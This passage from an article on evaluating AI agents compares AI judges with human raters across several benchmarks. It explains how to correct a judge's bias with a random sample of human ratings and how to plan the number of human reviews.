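A judge like this can use only what is in its prompt. That may be enough for a chat reply, but an agent may deliver a whole folder of code, and the agent's statement that the code works doesn't show that it does. Zhuge and colleagues therefore built a judge that is itself an agent. For each requirement in their DevAI benchmark, it maps the project's files, finds and opens the relevant ones, and looks up related passages in the trajectory before deciding whether the requirement was met.

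They added these abilities one at a time while judging the work of OpenHands. A judge that only answered the question matched the human experts' consensus on 65% of requirements. Adding the map raised this to 76%, opening files raised it to 82%, and finding the right files raised it to 90%. Adding passages from the trajectory made no difference for OpenHands. Adding a memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one wrong verdict led to others.

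The table shows how often each kind of judge matched the consensus when neither AI judge had the trajectories:

| | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI judge | 84.2% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Agent as judge | 88.5% | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| One expert, on average | 89.3% | 84.9% | 85.7% |
| Majority of three experts | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The agent judge did about as well as one expert and worse than three. The plain judge scored 84.2% on MetaGPT, only 6.2 points above what a judge that failed everything would have scored. On OpenHands, it found that the agent had met 11.5% of the requirements, while the experts found 42.9%.

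The agent judge's small errors could add up to a wrong count of solved tasks. A task counts as solved only if the agent meets every requirement, and the judge credited GPT-Pilot with three solved tasks when the experts found one.

The AI judge evaluated all three agents in 118 minutes for $30.58. The human experts took 86.5 hours and cost $1,297.50, but those totals cover three people and a long debate. Since the judge performed like a single expert, it is fairer to compare it with one expert's share of the first round, which was about 19 hours or $290, still more than nine times the judge's cost.

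### Newer comparisons with people

Those results date from 2024. In *HumanAgencyBench*, 468 people from Prolific rated 900 of the chatbots' replies, with about five raters per reply. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.583 between o3 and the average human score, and 0.320 between one person and the average of the others, so o3 matched the average better than a typical participant did.

An average of five people's opinions is noisy. If the participants differed only at random, these figures imply that even a judge that knew the average opinion perfectly would have reached an alpha of only about 0.75, so 0.583 is fairly good. When Sturgeon and colleagues examined the disagreements, they tended to agree with the AI judge, perhaps because the crowdworkers knew too little about the subject or spent too little time on it.

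How well a judge matches people also depends on what it is rating. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, compared human and AI ratings of 242 customer-service conversations with voice agents. A person needed roughly 24 to 36 minutes to rate one conversation. These are some of the average scores for the telecom conversations:

| | Human rater | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
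|---|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency | 0.875 | 0.963 | 0.985 |
| Safety of irreversible actions | 0.993 | 0.199 | 0.186 |
| Reaching the goal despite speech-recognition errors | 0.051 | 0.270 | 0.317 |

Part of the safety gap seems to come from conversations that the agent handed over to a human employee. A handover can be the safe and correct choice, such as when a customer's SIM card is locked, but the judges sometimes treated it as a failure to finish the task. The gap was much smaller in retail, where the human rater gave 0.694 and the judges gave 0.511 and 0.433.

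These are averages, so even the close match on turn efficiency doesn't show that the judges and the rater agreed about any particular conversation. The human scores also have problems. Some recall scores are above 1, which is impossible for a proportion, and one rater's retail averages are identical in all three versions of the experiment. But the telecom safety gap is too large for these problems to explain, since all three human raters gave scores far above the judges'.

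AI judges have done worst at predicting expert opinion on open-ended work. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers agreed on the better proposal only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which a researcher was very confident after the discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

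The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, and nearly all the others were statistically no better than chance. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

Some of Fable 5's errors arose because models tended to choose the proposal that answered the research question more directly, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies only about 23% on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same one. Removing the question raised the models' accuracy on the same-question pairs by 17 points. These figures are rough because there were only 18 such pairs, but better instructions might close part of the gap.

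Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of agents, but both scored near chance when judging proposals. Baig and colleagues still think that future models could judge proposals as well as the researchers did.

### What agreement with people proves

The researchers in *TASTE* had about six minutes per proposal before their discussions. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark measures whether a model shares the researchers' preferences, and nobody ran the experiments to find out which proposals were better.

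If raters make mistakes, agreement with them is a poor measure of a judge's accuracy. Suppose each verdict is a simple yes or no, and the raters are right 80% of the time:

| AI judge | Judge's accuracy | Agreement with raters |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 80% |
| Makes its own, independent mistakes | 80% | 68% |
| Copies the raters, mistakes included | 80% | 100% |

A perfect judge agrees with human raters less often than a judge that copies their mistakes. A judge that agrees with the raters 68% of the time may be just as accurate as they are. To tell these judges apart, an evaluator needs some items with known answers, such as reports with planted errors.

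Questions of preference may have no right answer, so it matters whose preferences the judge's verdicts match. Suppose a judge agrees with 80% of younger customers' verdicts but only 60% of older customers' verdicts. If a fifth of the customers are older, overall agreement is 76%, which looks acceptable but doesn't show the gap between the two groups.

Some evidence suggests that AI judges' ratings match those of some groups better than others. Occhipinti and colleagues found that language models' ratings were closest to those of white, college-educated people. The four AI judges in *HumanAgencyBench* agreed fairly closely, with alphas from 0.72 to 0.80. If they share a bias, averaging their scores will preserve it. The group a judge matches best may differ between judges and tasks, so an evaluator should compare the judge's ratings with those of each customer group separately.

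### Correcting the judge with a sample of human ratings

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between a cheap judge with an unknown bias and a human panel that is too expensive. The judge can rate every output, while people rate a random sample to measure how far off it is:

estimate = judge's average on all outputs + (human average − judge's average) on the sample

Suppose agents A and B each write sales reports for 2,000 requests, and the AI judge prefers A's report 58% of the time. People compare the reports for 200 of these requests, chosen at random, and prefer A's 49% of the time. On the same 200, the judge prefers A's 57% of the time. The judge favours A by about 8 points more than people do, so the corrected estimate is 58 − 8 = 50%.

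If the judge and the people agree on 90% of the 200, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of ±4.6 points. The human votes alone would give 49% ± 6.9 points. The judge alone would give 58% ± 2.2 points, which looks more precise but is wrong.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced this approach in the journal *Science* in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. It is closely related to an older statistical technique called control variates, which adjusts how strongly the judge's scores count:

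estimate = H̄ₙ + λ(J̄_N − J̄ₙ)

Here H̄ₙ and J̄ₙ are the human and judge averages on the n sampled outputs, and J̄_N is the judge's average on all N outputs. Setting λ = 1 gives the first formula, and λ = 0 ignores the judge. When N is so large that J̄_N is known almost exactly, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_H² − 2λρσ_Hσ_J + λ²σ_J²) / n

where σ_H and σ_J are the spreads of the human and judge scores and ρ is the correlation between them. The variance is smallest when λ = ρσ_H/σ_J, and it is then

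σ_H²(1 − ρ²) / n

Human votes alone would have a variance of σ_H²/n. The judge therefore saves a share ρ² of the human votes.

When votes are yes-or-no and both people and the judge choose each agent half the time, the correlation ρ between their votes is twice their agreement rate minus 1. A judge that agrees with people 90% of the time has a correlation of 0.8 and saves 64% of the human votes. At 66.5% agreement, which is about how often DSArena's judges agreed with users, the correlation is 0.33 and the saving is only 11%. GDPval's automatic grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

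Noise in human verdicts limits how many votes an AI judge can save. If the experts' votes were evenly split, a judge that agreed with each expert 71% of the time, as often as another expert does, would save only 18% of them.

The choice of λ matters when the judge is weak. If votes are balanced and agreement is below 75%, using λ = 1 makes the estimate less precise than ignoring the judge. At 66.5% agreement, the evaluator would need 34% more human votes than without a judge for the same precision.

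The correction moves the judge's result towards the opinions of whoever rated the sample. In the earlier example of a skewed pool, raters preferred agent A 57% of the time, while the population preferred it 49.5% of the time. A combined estimate using that pool would approach 57%, no matter how many outputs the judge rated. The human sample still has to be representative, or the evaluator has to weight it.

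### How many human reviews are still needed

Jane Paik Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the variance formula into a way of planning a study. The evaluator first decides how many human reviews, n*, would give enough precision without a judge. If the judge rates N outputs, the number of human reviews needed is

n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N)

Suppose n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.70. If the judge rates 2,000 outputs, 65 human reviews are enough. If it rates only 400, the evaluator needs 93. No number of judge ratings can reduce the human reviews below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 in this case.

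Because the evaluator selects the human sample at random, a poor judge makes the corrected estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. This is an advantage over the common practice of checking that a judge agrees with people on a small set and then discarding the human ratings.

The main risk is overestimating ρ² in a small trial. If the evaluator plans for a ρ² of 0.70 and collects 65 reviews, but the true value is 0.50, the result is only as precise as one from 126 human reviews. Kim recommends planning with a cautiously low value.

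People can review more of the outputs that the judge rates less accurately. In one of Kim's examples, the judge rates 500 outputs of a kind it handles well (ρ² = 0.8) and 500 of a kind it handles poorly (ρ² = 0.3). It is most efficient for people to review 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in total. By the same formula, reviewing both kinds at the same rate would take about 101 reviews, so the saving is small. The largest saving Kim reports is 12.9%.

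Kim's examples concern single responses, which are cheap to produce. For agents, the extra outputs can cost more than the reviews they replace. Suppose an evaluator wants the precision of 400 human reviews, each review costs $50, and ρ² is 0.64. If the judge rates 1,600 outputs, people need to review only 172, which saves $11,400. But the agent has to produce 1,200 more outputs. If each output costs $2 and each of the judge's ratings costs $0.50, the extra cost is $3,200, so the method is worthwhile. If each output costs $50, the standard budget for a Remote Labor Index project in July 2026, the extra outputs alone would cost $60,000.

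The method also treats human ratings as the standard for the judge, so it can correct a judge that differs from the raters but can't correct an error that all the raters make, such as overlooking the same broken formula.

### Showing raters the AI judge's answer

Letting the AI judge answer first and asking people to check its answers might be quicker. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* In the main experiment, crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from community discussions in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccination. Five people labelled each excerpt, with or without suggestions from GPT-4.

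The suggestions saved no time. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although an extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference. People did feel more confident in their answers when they had the suggestions.

The suggestions had a large effect on the labels. The overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40% without suggestions and 81% to 87% with them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent the increase. The label for people who based their vaccination decision on data went from 4 excerpts to 19.

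GPT-4 also appeared much more accurate when judged against the assisted labels, although its own labels were the same in both cases. Its average F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

Labels that people choose after seeing a model's answer can't provide an independent check on that model. Some of the model's suggestions may still have been improvements, since the task was subjective and crowdworkers can miss things. Experts might also be harder to influence, which Schroeder and colleagues did not test.

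The same effect would distort a combined estimate. In the example with 2,000 pairs of sales reports, the human raters preferred A's report 49% of the time, and the judge preferred it 57% of the time on the same sample. If seeing the judge's verdicts raised the human figure to 55%, the measured bias would shrink from 8 points to 2, and the final estimate would rise from 50% to 56%. The raters would probably also agree with each other more, because they would all have seen the same verdicts.

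### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

An evaluator who wants to use both can proceed as follows:

1. **Sort the questions.** Use a program for anything it can compute, such as whether the total revenue is correct. Use an AI judge for concrete criteria, on which MKA's judge agreed with experts 96% of the time. Give people the questions about preference, and those on which a wrong verdict could do serious harm.

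2. **Set up and test the judge.** Let it open the files instead of relying on the agent's summary. In pairwise comparisons, show it each pair in both orders. Include some deliverables with planted errors, so that the test doesn't depend only on agreement with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises tuning the judge on different items from those that people will rate for the final result. Otherwise the judge will look better than it is.

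3. **Run a small trial with people.** The same guide recommends at least 30 human ratings for each condition and measure, but 30 is a bare minimum. If the correlation in such a trial is 0.8, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.90, so the judge might save 38% of the human votes or 81%. Unell and colleagues' method of choosing which items people rate can give a better estimate of a judge's reliability. It doesn't produce a simple random sample, however, so the evaluator should draw a new one for the correction.

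4. **Calculate whether the judge is worth using.** Put a cautious value of ρ² into Kim's formula and include the cost of the extra agent runs. If the saving is small, use only human raters.

5. **Collect the main human ratings.** Choose outputs at random, separately for each agent, because the judge may favour one agent's style. Recruit raters from the target population and hide the judge's verdicts from them. An evaluator who wants to stop as soon as the result is clear needs a method designed for this, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026). Ordinary margins of error are generally too narrow if the results decide when to stop.

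6. **Publish all the estimates.** Readers should see the human average, the judge's average and the corrected result, along with the number of human ratings. If different groups of people will use the agent, report the results for each group that has enough ratings.

7. **Look for severe errors separately.** Have experts inspect every deliverable that the judge flags as dangerous, plus a random sample of the rest to find out what it misses. Keep the flagged cases out of the calculation of the average unless they are weighted correctly, since they are not typical of the agent's work.

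8. **Collect new human ratings for each new agent.** A correction measured on last year's agents may not work for this year's, as the Center for AI Safety found when its judge, adjusted on older agents, was far too lenient with GPT-5.5.
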